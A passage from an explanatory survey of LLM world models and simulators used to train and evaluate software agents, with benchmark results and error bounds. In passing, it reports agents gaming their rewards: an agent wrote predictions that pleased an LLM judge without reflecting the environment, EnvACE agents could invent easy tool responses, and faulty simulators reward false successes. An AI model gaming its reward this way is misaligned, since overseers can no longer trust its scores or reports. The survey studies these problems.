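3. **Score.** GPT-4o gives each predicted result 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong.
4. **Act.** The agent takes the best action on the real site, reads the real page and starts again.

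WebDreamer simulates and scores each action several times and averages the scores:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{score}\big(\text{sim}_i(o_t, a)\big)$$

Suppose three simulations of "Apply coupon" score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.67. Three simulations of "Place order" score 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.33; the first was rated 1 by mistake, because the rating didn't account for the coupon. The agent applies the coupon first because that action has the higher average.

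Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with both an agent that acts directly and tree search, which tries actions on the site itself. To return to an earlier state, tree search resets the site and repeats the actions that led there, so it works on a self-hosted copy but not on a live shop. VisualWebArena has 233 tasks on self-hosted sites, while the other two tests have about 100 tasks each on live sites.

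| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | Seconds per VisualWebArena shopping task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% | 88 |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 179 |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as simulator | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% | – |
| Tree search | 26.2% | – | – | 786 |

With GPT-4o as the simulator, the gains on the live sites were 11 and 5 tasks. Most of the improvement disappeared when the model scored the actions without the simulation.

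The simulator also has to be good enough. Dreamer-7B is a small model trained on 3.1 million recorded web actions. Before that training, the same model helped the agent on Online-Mind2Web, but on the other two tests the agent did slightly worse with it than when acting directly.

WebDreamer worked best on Online-Mind2Web when it simulated only one step. With two or three steps it still beat acting directly, but by less. To simulate a second step, the language model has to predict the agent's next action, and it tends to predict one that suits the task even if the predicted page doesn't offer it. After a click on "Returns policy", for example, it might predict a click on "Place order", although the returns page has no such button. Every first click then seems to lead to a purchase, so the scores no longer separate good clicks from bad ones.

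Fang and colleagues also used WebEvolver's simulator for lookahead. In both systems, the developers decided when the agent would consult the simulator. A 2026 study by Qian and colleagues, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites, reported that agents did badly when they had to decide for themselves, failing to call the simulator at useful moments or to work its predictions into their plans.

### Learning from what the terminal prints

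An agent that has learned to predict the results of its actions doesn't need to call a simulator before each one. Its rollouts already contain the data for learning to predict, since the terminal's real output follows every command. Ordinary RL shows the agent this output but trains it only on its own actions.

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained on both. They added a second term to the GRPO loss:

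$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}} = -\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t \in O} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $O$ is the set of tokens that the terminal printed, and λ is 0.05. The model already calculates these probabilities when it processes the rollout, so the extra term needs no further rollouts and very little computation. If eight attempts to repair the kettle shop's software all fail, GRPO gives the model no training signal, but the extra term still lets it learn from the error messages what each command does.

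The team tested the agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, with five attempts at each. An 8-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 12 of its 445 attempts after ordinary GRPO and in 23 after ECHO. A 14-billion-parameter agent improved from 23 successes to 48. But an agent first trained to imitate about 15,000 expert rollouts improved only from 34 to 35, although it gained more on easier tests. Predicting the terminal may therefore teach some of the same things as expert demonstrations.

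ECHO also made the agents better at predicting output from commands that another model had chosen. The average probability (a geometric mean) that the larger agent gave to the correct token rose from 79% to 93% on tasks similar to the training tasks, and from 68% to 73% on one set of less familiar tasks. GRPO alone hardly changed these figures.

The weight λ has to stay small. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into rollouts whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. An agent might, for example, keep listing the same empty folder.

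Shrivastava and colleagues also continued training one agent on prediction alone, without rewards. At the best point in this training, its success rate was 10.0 percentage points higher on Python scripting tasks and 5.2 points higher on a second set, but 3.9 points lower on a third. They suggest the results differed because Python's error messages often point directly to what needs fixing, while the tasks in the third set depend more on files and settings that the terminal doesn't show.

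### Trying what the expert didn't do

An expert's demonstration shows only what happens after correct actions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the agent suggest alternatives to the expert's action at each step, try them in the environment and record the results. For example, if the expert filled in the address before clicking "Place order", the agent might click the button without filling it in and record the error message. The agent learned first to predict these results, and then to copy the expert.

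Compared with copying alone, this raised the success rates of three small models by 4.6 to 18.4 points on WebShop and by 4.7 to 5.5 points on ALFWorld. On WebArena-Lite, the gain was only four to six tasks out of 165. Agents trained on these recordings also stayed ahead after GRPO training on all three benchmarks where this was tested.

In a second version, the agent compared the two results and wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better. Training on these explanations raised success on a travel-planning test by 12.8 to 15.0 points. Training on explanations written without seeing the alternatives' results lowered one model's WebShop success from 47.3% to 25.0%. The explanations evidently helped because they were based on the recorded results.

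But collecting them requires returning to the same page to try another action, so this method, like tree search, doesn't suit a live shop.

### Matching the meaning instead of the words

The two methods above reward exact wording. If the real page reads "Cart: 1 item" and the agent predicts "Your basket contains one kettle", the prediction is useful but most of its tokens are wrong. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, which rewards predictions for having the right meaning. The agent reasons about an action and predicts the next observation. An embedding model E then turns the prediction and the real observation into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings:

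$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{o}_{t+1}),\, E(o_{t+1})\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold τ is 0.2 for ALFWorld. The agent learns from this reward through GRPO, with no expert data and no information about whether it completed the task. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
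| Predicting the exact wording | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| RL on real tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Exact wording, then RL on real tasks | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then RL on real tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

In a control experiment, the agent trained on the same data but was rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. It reached 15.1% and 32.2%, so nearly all of RWML's gain came from learning to predict.

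Training on exact wording made these agents worse, but it helped the agents in ECHO and Early Experience. One likely reason is that those agents also trained on actions, either at the same time or afterwards. Similarly, the agents that got worse recovered most of their lost performance after RL on real tasks.

People checked whether each prediction contained everything needed for the task, without knowing which model had made it. RWML raised the share that did from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-bench. The reward still misses some errors. Embeddings change very little when a structured response is missing a field, so the researchers used word overlap instead for tool outputs on τ²-bench. A predicted balance of $36 would probably pass either check when the correct balance is $35.

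They also tried having a language model grade the agent's predictions from 0 to 1. On ALFWorld, the agent learned to write predictions that earned high grades without showing any understanding of the environment, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

### A warm-up for a stronger agent

The Qwen team used the reward from its simulator training, which combines a judge's scores with checks by short programs, to train an agent with 35 billion parameters. Each exercise asked for a single prediction, and the agent called no tools. The team then tested it on multi-step tasks without further training:

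| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.25 | 39.55 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.47 | 67.86 |
| WideSearch, item F1 | 33.38 | 46.17 |
| Claw-Eval | 53.60 | 64.88 |

This agent was far stronger than the ones in the other experiments, so its gains can't come only from learning basic commands. Its score on Claw-Eval improved even though the prediction training included no similar data.

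The agent's reasoning suggests how the training helped. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before the warm-up, the agent kept changing the delivery settings until time ran out. After it, the agent correctly predicted that the server would check its list of known recipients before deciding where to send a message, so it added the addresses to that list. Across the Terminal-Bench steps where the agent wrote down a prediction, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

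The experiment's only baseline is the same agent before the warm-up. RL on a different kind of reasoning task might have produced part of the gain, and a control like RWML's would have shown how much.

### EnvACE: playing both parts

*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent without the real environment. The agent calls a tool, writes the tool's response itself and continues from there. A checking program or a language model then grades the whole rollout, and the grade applies to both the agent's actions and the tool responses it wrote.

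EnvACE doesn't compare these responses with those of real software. An agent could leave the address blank, write "Order confirmed" as the software's response, and earn a reward for both. Practice in a separate simulator has the same weakness, but in EnvACE the agent also has a direct incentive to make the environment easy. EnvACE still does better than ordinary GRPO on software whose responses the agent doesn't write, scoring 36.7% on τ²-bench compared with 31.2%.

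The agent can also rehearse a task privately before attempting it, which provides lookahead like WebDreamer's without a second model. Two rehearsals raised the τ²-bench score from 31.4% to 38.0% in a single run, while rehearsals by the untrained model raised it only to 32.2%. However, the EnvACE agent reached 36.7% without rehearsing in the main tests, which used less random sampling, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks.

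### Predicting or practising?

| Method | What the prediction has to match | Real interaction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Early Experience | Exact wording of the real result | Expert rollouts and trials of other actions |
| ECHO | Exact wording of the real output | Full RL in real terminals |
| RWML | Meaning of the real observation | The agent's own recorded rollouts |
| Qwen-AgentWorld's warm-up | Real response, as assessed by a judge and programs | Recorded sessions |
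| EnvACE | Nothing; only the task's outcome counts | None during training |

In the first four methods, real software supplies the correct answer, so the agent can't earn a reward by completing a purchase that exists only in a simulator. The agent can still exploit a weak measure of accuracy, as it did with RWML's language-model judge. That affects what it learns about the shop, whereas a faulty simulator can directly reward the agent for ordering without an address.

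A separate simulator, however, can keep generating practice after the recordings run out. Different agents can also practise in the same simulator, while each agent has to learn to predict for itself.

None of these papers compares the two approaches on equal data. EnvACE comes closest, because Xu and colleagues also trained a version with separate models for acting and for writing the responses. That version scored 35.5% on τ²-bench, 1.2 points less than the single model, but neither version learned to write responses from real recordings. The Qwen team tried both approaches on WideSearch, where practice in invented worlds helped somewhat more than the warm-up, but the two experiments used different training data.

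RWML and DreamGym seem to need similar amounts of data. RWML used about 6,100 real ALFWorld rollouts, and DreamGym's simulator learned from 5,200. To compare them fairly, researchers could give both methods the same rollouts and amount of compute, then test the agents on the same real tasks.

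## How is a simulator's fidelity measured, and how good are today's?

Fidelity is how closely a simulator's responses match those of the real environment. A survey by Li and colleagues arranges the tests in order: whether single predictions are accurate, whether they stay consistent over many steps, whether the agent would behave as it would in the real environment, and whether the simulator is useful. A simulator can do well on one of these tests and badly on the next. Today's best simulators reproduce small, rule-based worlds almost perfectly. With larger software, they often give the agent a correct response but get the hidden state behind it wrong.

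### Four places to look for a gap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a definition from robotics. For a policy π, the gap is:

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

Here $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same measure of performance, such as the success rate, in the simulator and in the real environment. If an agent buys the right kettle in 80% of simulated attempts and 55% of real ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. The paper traces such gaps to four sources, which in the kettle shop might look like this:

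| Source | Simulated shop | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tidy product names in English | Typing errors and several languages |
| Action | One "Buy" button | Three similar buttons, one of which starts a subscription |
| Transition | Every order goes through | Some orders time out |
| Reward | 1 for the right kettle | The delivery fee and the time taken matter too |

The paper's main example is an observation gap. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, a GPT-5 agent's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%. Agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the tool expected English. A simulated tool that accepted the Chinese value would hide the problem.

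A simulator can be inaccurate even when the gap between simulated and real success rates is zero. If, out of 100 purchases, it wrongly accepts 20 bad ones and wrongly rejects 20 good ones, the errors cancel out and the two rates are equal. Researchers therefore also compare individual predictions and tasks.

### Is the next page identical?

The strictest test of a single step is exact match, which counts a prediction as correct only if it is the same as the recorded response. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used it in five text environments. They compared seven general-purpose models, which received only a prompt with up to three examples, with a small model trained on recordings of each environment. The scores are percentages of steps:

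| Environment | Best prompted model | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 66.1 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Training raised scores in every environment, but ALFWorld and ScienceWorld scored highest partly because of their set-up. In both, the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. In WebShop, by contrast, it had to invent the search results.

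Exact match penalises harmless differences. A confirmation page with a different order number fails, and so does a TextWorld room described correctly in other words. Exact match also can't detect errors in anything the page doesn't show. After selling one of three kettles, a simulated shop can produce a perfect confirmation page but still list three in stock two clicks later.

### Does it mean the same thing?

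Similarity measures give partial credit. Some, such as BLEU, count shared words, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words. Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried both in *How To Train Your World Model* and found that the scores hardly varied between simulators that behaved very differently. They reported a language model's ratings instead.

Similarity can even rank two predictions the wrong way round. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, took an agent's next action and damaged the page before it in two ways. One version lost content that the agent didn't need, and the other lost the item that the agent was about to use. A good measure should give the first version the higher score:

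| Measure | Irrelevant content removed | Needed item removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Whether an agent picks the same action | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| BehR | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The blue kettle is one line on a page of search results, so a page without it still scores nearly perfectly on the first three measures. Huang and colleagues introduced BehR, the reward mentioned earlier that depends on the agent's next action.

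Judges can do better with more guidance. AgentWorldBench, the Qwen team's test for *Qwen-AgentWorld*, has 2,170 steps from sessions in which strong agents used real software. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real response and gives it the same five scores used in the simulator's training. It again accepts any plausible value for unpredictable details such as timestamps.

The team chose GPT-5.2 as the judge because it was best at telling real responses from simulated ones. Two other judges gave different absolute scores but ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99.

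The highest average was 58.71 out of 100, for the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model, followed by GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Because the Qwen team had trained its model on these scores, the small lead is weak evidence that it is the better simulator. The best scores for individual kinds of software ranged from about 70, for desktops and MCP tools, to 37.82, for search engines, whose current results a simulator can't access. The best score for websites was 54.66.

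### EnvSimBench: checking the hidden state

A judge given only the confirmation page can't check the stock count. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) checks both the visible output and the underlying state. An agent called tools in program-based environments from EnvScaler, and a program saved the entire state before and after each call. The benchmark contains 400 of these transitions from 167 environments.

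The task is easier than ordinary simulation in one respect. The simulator receives the complete current state, the tool call and the tool's code, so it doesn't have to remember anything from earlier in the session. It predicts the response and lists the changes to the state. Two scores, each 0 or 1, then compare the prediction with what the program really did:

$$\text{FM} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{o} = o], \qquad \text{CM} = \mathbf{1}[\text{Apply}(s, \hat{\Delta}) = s']$$

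Feedback Match (FM) requires the predicted response $\hat o$ to be exactly right. Config Match (CM) applies the predicted changes $\hat\Delta$ to the old state $s$ and requires the result to equal the real new state $s'$. For example, ordering a kettle changes the stock, the balance and the list of orders. A simulator that correctly responds "Order confirmed" but doesn't update the balance scores 1 on FM and 0 on CM.

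Liu, Hui and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models without letting them reason first. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, often left out the brackets and labels around a message, which made their responses fail the exact comparison. The table therefore gives feedback scores for the other five:

| Changes to the state | Transitions | Response exactly right (five models) | State exactly right (seven models) |
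|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 71–84% | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 80–96% | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 65–82% | 9–18% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 26–74% | 4–28% |

A simulator that always predicted "no change" would get 100% in the first row, so the near-perfect state scores there are not very impressive. Over the 300 transitions that changed something, the models got between 10% and 23% right. They did somewhat better on a few of the largest updates because these repeated one pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

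An agent would not notice many of these errors. If it reads "Order confirmed", it has no reason to suspect that the balance is wrong. For four of the models, the response was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of the cases where the model got an update of three or more changes wrong. The paper's breakdown for updates of three to six changes gives higher rates, with 15 of the 16 between 58% and 90%. By contrast, Claude and MiniMax's formatting errors were easy to spot.

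Some models also applied rules that the real program didn't have. In one case, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and the real program accepted them. Three models wrongly rejected them because of latitudes such as 38.75, and a fourth treated them as duplicates, although they were more than eleven days apart. A simulated shop might similarly refuse a valid order by applying a purchase limit that is common in real shops but absent from the one being simulated.

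The scores probably understate how useful the predictions are, because one wrong value fails the whole update and some values depend on the computer's clock. In one update with five changes, Qwen3.5 found all five but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. Such values appeared in 23% to 28% of the failed updates with three or more changes, so most failures had some other cause. The test set also has as few as four transitions for some numbers of changes, but a second set, with 100 transitions for each number from 0 to 12, showed the same decline: 53% to 81% correct with one change, 22% to 39% with two and 1% to 6% with five.

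Letting the models reason before answering made little difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19% on transitions that changed the state, but the best score rose only from 23.0% to 24.7%, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%. Reasoning largely fixed Claude's formatting problem. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 6,230 transitions from other environments, predicted about 27% of the state changes correctly, more than any general-purpose model.

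GPT-5.4 scores much higher on AgentWorldBench, where it averages 58.25, than on EnvSimBench, where it gets 22.7%, partly because AgentWorldBench gives partial credit, accepts any plausible timestamp and grades only what the agent sees. The last difference probably matters most, since GPT-5.4's visible response was exactly right by EnvSimBench's strict standard in 75.7% of the transitions that changed the state.

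### Newer models and longer histories

In most simulators, the model has to infer the current state from the history. In October 2026, *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues) tested this with 1,632 items, each targeting one skill, such as remembering a value from many turns earlier. The simulator is given the session so far and a final action, and its answer has to contain the right values.

GPT-6 Astra passed 49.57% of the items, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%. Across all 20 models, the average was 43.49% when the action changed nothing. It fell to 5.10% when the action also changed things not named in it, as when ordering a kettle lowers the account balance. Most of these items also depended on an event more than 40 turns back, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of the two difficulties. GPT-6 Astra passed 33.5% of the 952 items with both difficulties, while the median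 for the other models was 2.2%.

The team discarded any item that a model could solve without the skill it tests, so these percentages don't measure how often a simulator would get an ordinary click wrong. The scores for four Claude models are too low because refusals count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 items, nearly all because of safeguards against cyberattacks. It passed 26.35% of all items, or about 45% of those it answered, although the refused items may have been harder.

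The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model passed only 14.46% and scored below the median general-purpose model on 14 of the 19 skills. It scored 56.39 on AgentWorldBench, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several larger open models. The two benchmarks compare it with different models, but its training evidently helped more with writing realistic responses than with tracking what had changed.

### Replaying simulated actions for real

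A more practical test is to let an agent finish a task in the simulator, then carry out the same actions in the real environment. If the simulated shop sold a kettle that the real shop doesn't stock, the replay fails. *From Word to World* divides the success rate on replay by the agent's normal success rate in the real environment, and calls the result the consistency ratio. The averages for seven agents were:

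| Environment | Success, real | Success, simulated | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

TextWorld's ratio was 0.92 even though the simulator matched only 71% of single steps exactly, so many of the mismatches must have been harmless. WebShop's ratio was lower, mainly because of its search results. When the simulator started from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

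The ratio also depends on the agent. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the seven, succeeded in 6% of real WebShop tasks but only 1% on replay. The simulator had learned from recordings of GPT-4o, a stronger agent that seldom made the same odd choices. In a smaller ScienceWorld experiment, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the simulator learned from recordings of four other agents. An agent at the start of RL also makes many odd choices. AgentWorldBench doesn't test how a simulator responds to them, because its sessions all come from strong agents.

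A high ratio can be misleading, because the successes may come from different tasks. Huang and colleagues therefore count how many of the tasks that the agent solved for real it also solves on replay:

$$\text{CR}_{pw} = \frac{\text{tasks solved both for real and on replay}}{\text{tasks solved for real}}$$

One team tested the *From Word to World* simulator with a Qwen3-8B agent on 200 WebShop tasks. The agent solved 29 tasks when it acted in the real environment and 24 when its actions from the simulator were replayed there, for a consistency ratio of 0.83. But only 10 tasks were solved both ways, so the pairwise ratio, which counts only those tasks, was 0.34. The other 14 replay successes were on tasks the agent had failed when it acted in the real environment. The team had turned off random sampling, so chance in the agent's choices shouldn't explain much of the mismatch.

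Replay is a harsh test in one way, because the agent can't react when the real page differs from the simulated one. It also requires resetting the real environment, which may not be possible with, for example, a hospital's record system.

### Would the agent do the same thing next?

BehR scores a single step without any replay. It compares the average log-probability per token, $\bar\ell$, that a fixed reference agent gives to the next recorded action on the predicted page and on the real one:

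$$R = -\,\big|\,\bar\ell_{\text{pred}} - \bar\ell_{\text{real}}\,\big|$$

Suppose the recorded action is a click on the blue kettle. If the reference agent gives each token of that action a probability of 80% on the real page and 40% on the predicted one, R is −0.69. Huang and colleagues convert this to a score between 0 and 1 by taking $e^R$, which gives 0.5. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same score, so BehR also penalises a predicted page that makes the right choice too obvious, for example by leaving out every other kettle.

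Huang and colleagues used this score as a reward to train the *From Word to World* simulator further. Across 16 combinations of simulator, environment and agent, the pairwise ratio rose in 13 and stayed the same in three. For the Qwen3-8B agent on WebShop, it rose from 10 of 29 tasks to 14. Exact match on WebShop barely changed, from 79.05% to 79.19%, so it would not have shown the improvement. But with two other models as the reference agent, the same agent's pairwise ratio improved by only one task or not at all. The team also trained each simulator only once.

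BehR also fails to detect a wrong stock count that the confirmation page doesn't show. The error affects the score only when a later page shows the count and the agent's choice depends on it.

### Does success in the simulator predict real success?

A simulator can rank agents correctly and still greatly inflate the scores of weak ones. In Huang and colleagues' tests before BehR training, agents' rankings in the simulator and the real environment correlated at 0.95 on WebShop and 0.85 on TextWorld. But on TextWorld, the small Qwen3-0.6B agent appeared to solve 85 of 200 tasks in the simulator and solved none in the real game, because the simulator accepted actions that the game would have blocked. After BehR training, false successes fell to 19.

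A simulator that ranks two finished agents correctly may be good enough for choosing between them. But in RL, each of those 85 false successes would have earned a reward.

*PrimeSim* (2026) makes the same comparison for a model that generates video of a robot arm at work. The model's developers ran eight versions of a robot policy from the same 300 starting positions, both in the generated video and in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator that served as the reference. PrimeSim ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, and its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average. Another video model was off by 8.3 points and underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, so a developer using it to pick the best version might have chosen the wrong one. Because LIBERO is itself a simulator, the test doesn't show how well either model predicts the behaviour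 of a physical robot.

More often, developers compare the pictures. The decibel scores for GameNGen, the Doom simulator, are peak signal-to-noise ratios:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between predicted and real pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 to 255. Suppose a game shows a one-pixel white ball on a black screen of 64 by 64 pixels. A model that omits only the ball scores 36 decibels, much better than GameNGen's 22.4, but nobody could play the game. Human raters would notice the missing ball, but those in the GameNGen study saw only clips of a few seconds.

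Tests of longer videos mostly check shapes and appearance, according to *World Agent* (2026). They can show whether a tower stays square, but not whether a player who put three arrows in a chest will find three there later. *World Agent* tests this kind of memory in language models instead. It gives a model a world with an explicit state to keep running, then compares the result with correct answers fixed in advance.

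### Do higher scores mean better-trained agents?

The best evidence linking a simulator's fidelity to how much agents improve is the OpenClaw experiment. Agents improved much more after practising in Qwen-AgentWorld, which scored 58.71 on AgentWorldBench, than in Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model that scored 50.81. Agents trained in Deshpande's diffusion simulator also did better than those trained in the ordinary one. The diffusion simulator's text was more realistic, but its responses were also more varied, which may have helped the agents just as much. Each experiment compares only two simulators, too few to show how much a given rise in fidelity improves agents.

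Ashok and colleagues compared more simulators, though their agents used them to choose actions, not to train. For each of 20 combinations of environment and language model, they built four simulators: one with only a prompt, one with random examples, one that retrieved similar examples and one trained on recordings. A judge rated the simulators' predictions, and the team measured the reward an agent earned with each simulator. In 13 of the 20 combinations, the simulator with the highest fidelity also brought the highest reward, and in one more it tied for the highest.

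Most of the exceptions were in TextWorld and in a negotiation game, where the differences in reward were often small. In TextWorld, three of the four language models earned the most reward with the prompted simulator, although its predictions were less accurate than those of the trained and retrieving simulators. In WebShop, the strongest agent did much worse with a poor simulator than with none. It earned 60% of the reward it would have got with a perfect simulator when it used the prompted one, compared with 90% with no simulator and 94% with the trained one.

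*From Word to World*, however, found that agents trained to copy 1,000 successful rollouts from its WebShop simulator did about as well as agents trained to copy 1,000 real ones, even though that simulator was the least consistent of the four in the replay test. Simulator errors may matter less when agents copy only successes, because the agents never see attempts that the simulator wrongly rejected.

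The Qwen team's search experiments show why a single fidelity score may be a poor guide to a simulator's value for training. Every simulator scored lowest on the search part of AgentWorldBench, largely because the judge checks facts against the real web. But training agents with simulated search produced one of the team's largest gains. Those searches took place in invented worlds, so the simulator didn't need real-world facts. It had to follow its database, answer queries consistently and withhold enough information that the agent had to keep searching. AgentWorldBench's search score only partly measures those abilities.

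## How much simulator error can training tolerate?

Suppose a simulator gets each step right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and any one of them ruins the rollout, 60% of 10-step rollouts are usable, but only 21% of 30-step rollouts are. Researchers call this compounding error. To keep 90% of 30-step rollouts usable, the simulator would have to get 99.65% of steps right.

Both assumptions often fail. Many errors don't ruin a rollout, such as a wrong name for a related product that the agent never opens. Errors also cluster. If half of all sessions involve coupons, and the simulator is wrong on 10% of the steps in those sessions and on none in the others, average per-step accuracy is still 95%, but 52% of 30-step rollouts contain no errors. But an error can also cause more errors, because it becomes part of the simulator's next input.

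How far an error spreads depends on the software. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) studied simulated and real control systems and found that a system's dynamics most strongly influenced the size and shape of long-range errors. In a simulated online shop, a wrong product name disappears when the agent leaves the page, but a wrong account balance affects every later purchase.

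### The simulation lemma

The "simulation lemma" of Kearns and Singh (2002) bounds how much a policy's return, which is its total discounted reward, can differ between the simulator and the real environment. The bound depends on two worst-case errors. The reward error $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest mistake in the reward for any action. The transition error $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state. If the real shop always confirms a certain order and the simulator confirms it 99% of the time, the share for that order is 1%.

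With a discount γ of 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 20, so the task has an effective length of 20 steps. If no reward is larger than 1, the argument goes as follows:

1. Mistakes in the reward cost at most $\varepsilon_R$ per step, or $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ over the whole task.
2. At each step, the simulator takes a wrong turn with a probability of at most $\varepsilon_P$.
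3. After a wrong turn, everything that follows may differ, which puts at most γ/(1−γ) of later reward at stake.
4. The simulator can take a wrong turn at any step, so the expected loss per step, $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$, again adds up over the effective length.

Together, these steps give:

$$\big|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{sim}}\big| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

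For transition errors, the limit grows roughly with the square of the effective length, because a longer task has more chances for an error and more to lose from each one. With a transition error of 1%, the limit is 3.8 for an effective length of 20 steps and 15.6 for 40 steps.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula overcounts. It assumes that the simulator can misplace more probability at every step, even when there is none left to misplace. They instead tracked the overlap between simulated and real outcomes, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon_P)^t$ after t steps. This is the arithmetic from the start of the section, now as a worst case. For an effective length of 20 steps and no reward error, the two limits are:

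| Transition error | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 5% | 19 | 9.7 | 20 |
| 10% | 38 | 13.1 | 20 |

No general limit can be lower than the paper's. In its example, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the simulator has a small chance at each step of entering a state that never gives a reward again.

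Most errors do less damage. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested a related limit on 525 combinations of simple control problems and faulty models in *On Training in Imagination* (2026). The limit held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual difference, though in a few cases it was almost exact. Their limit assumes that small changes in the state have limited effects. This isn't always true of websites, where one missing digit in a card number produces an error instead of a confirmation.

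### What DreamGym's theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues used the simulation lemma to prove a lower bound on how much an agent trained in DreamGym improves in the real environment. For an update from policy π to π′, the bound is:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; G \;-\; \frac{4\gamma V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta \;-\; 2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right)$$

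J is the real return, and G is the estimated gain in the simulator. The next term penalizes changing the policy, where δ limits how much the update changes the agent's choices on any page. The last term penalizes simulator error, and is doubled because the error affects the returns of both policies. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $V_{\max}$ is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

With a discount of 0.95, a maximum reward of 1 and a transition error of 0.01, the transition part of the penalty is 15.2. If a task's only reward is 1 for success, its return is at most 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. The penalty for changing the policy can be even larger. It is 304 when δ is 0.01, even with a perfect simulator.

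Part of the problem is that the formula allows for a reward at every step, while most web tasks give only one. For a ten-step task with a single reward at the end, Lobel and Parr's overlap rule gives a more useful limit. With a transition error of 1% and correct grading, a policy's simulated and real success rates can differ by at most 9.6 percentage points. If an agent's success rate rises by 30 points in the simulator, it must rise by at least 11 points in the real environment.

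But this still requires an error of at most 1% for every action on every page. If the simulated shop always accepts an order without an address and the real shop always refuses it, $\varepsilon_P$ is 1, however accurate the rest of the simulator is. Similarly, if the judge always passes one kind of failed purchase, $\varepsilon_R$ is 1.

Chen and colleagues take the theorem to mean that a simulator needs correct feedback and plausible transitions, but not strict fidelity. Yet $\varepsilon_P$ is a strict measure of fidelity, because it measures the worst-case gap between the simulator's predictions and reality. They apply it to a simplified text representation, a list of page elements, so mistakes in code or layout don't count. But within that list, a wrong name for a related product counts as much as a wrongly accepted order.

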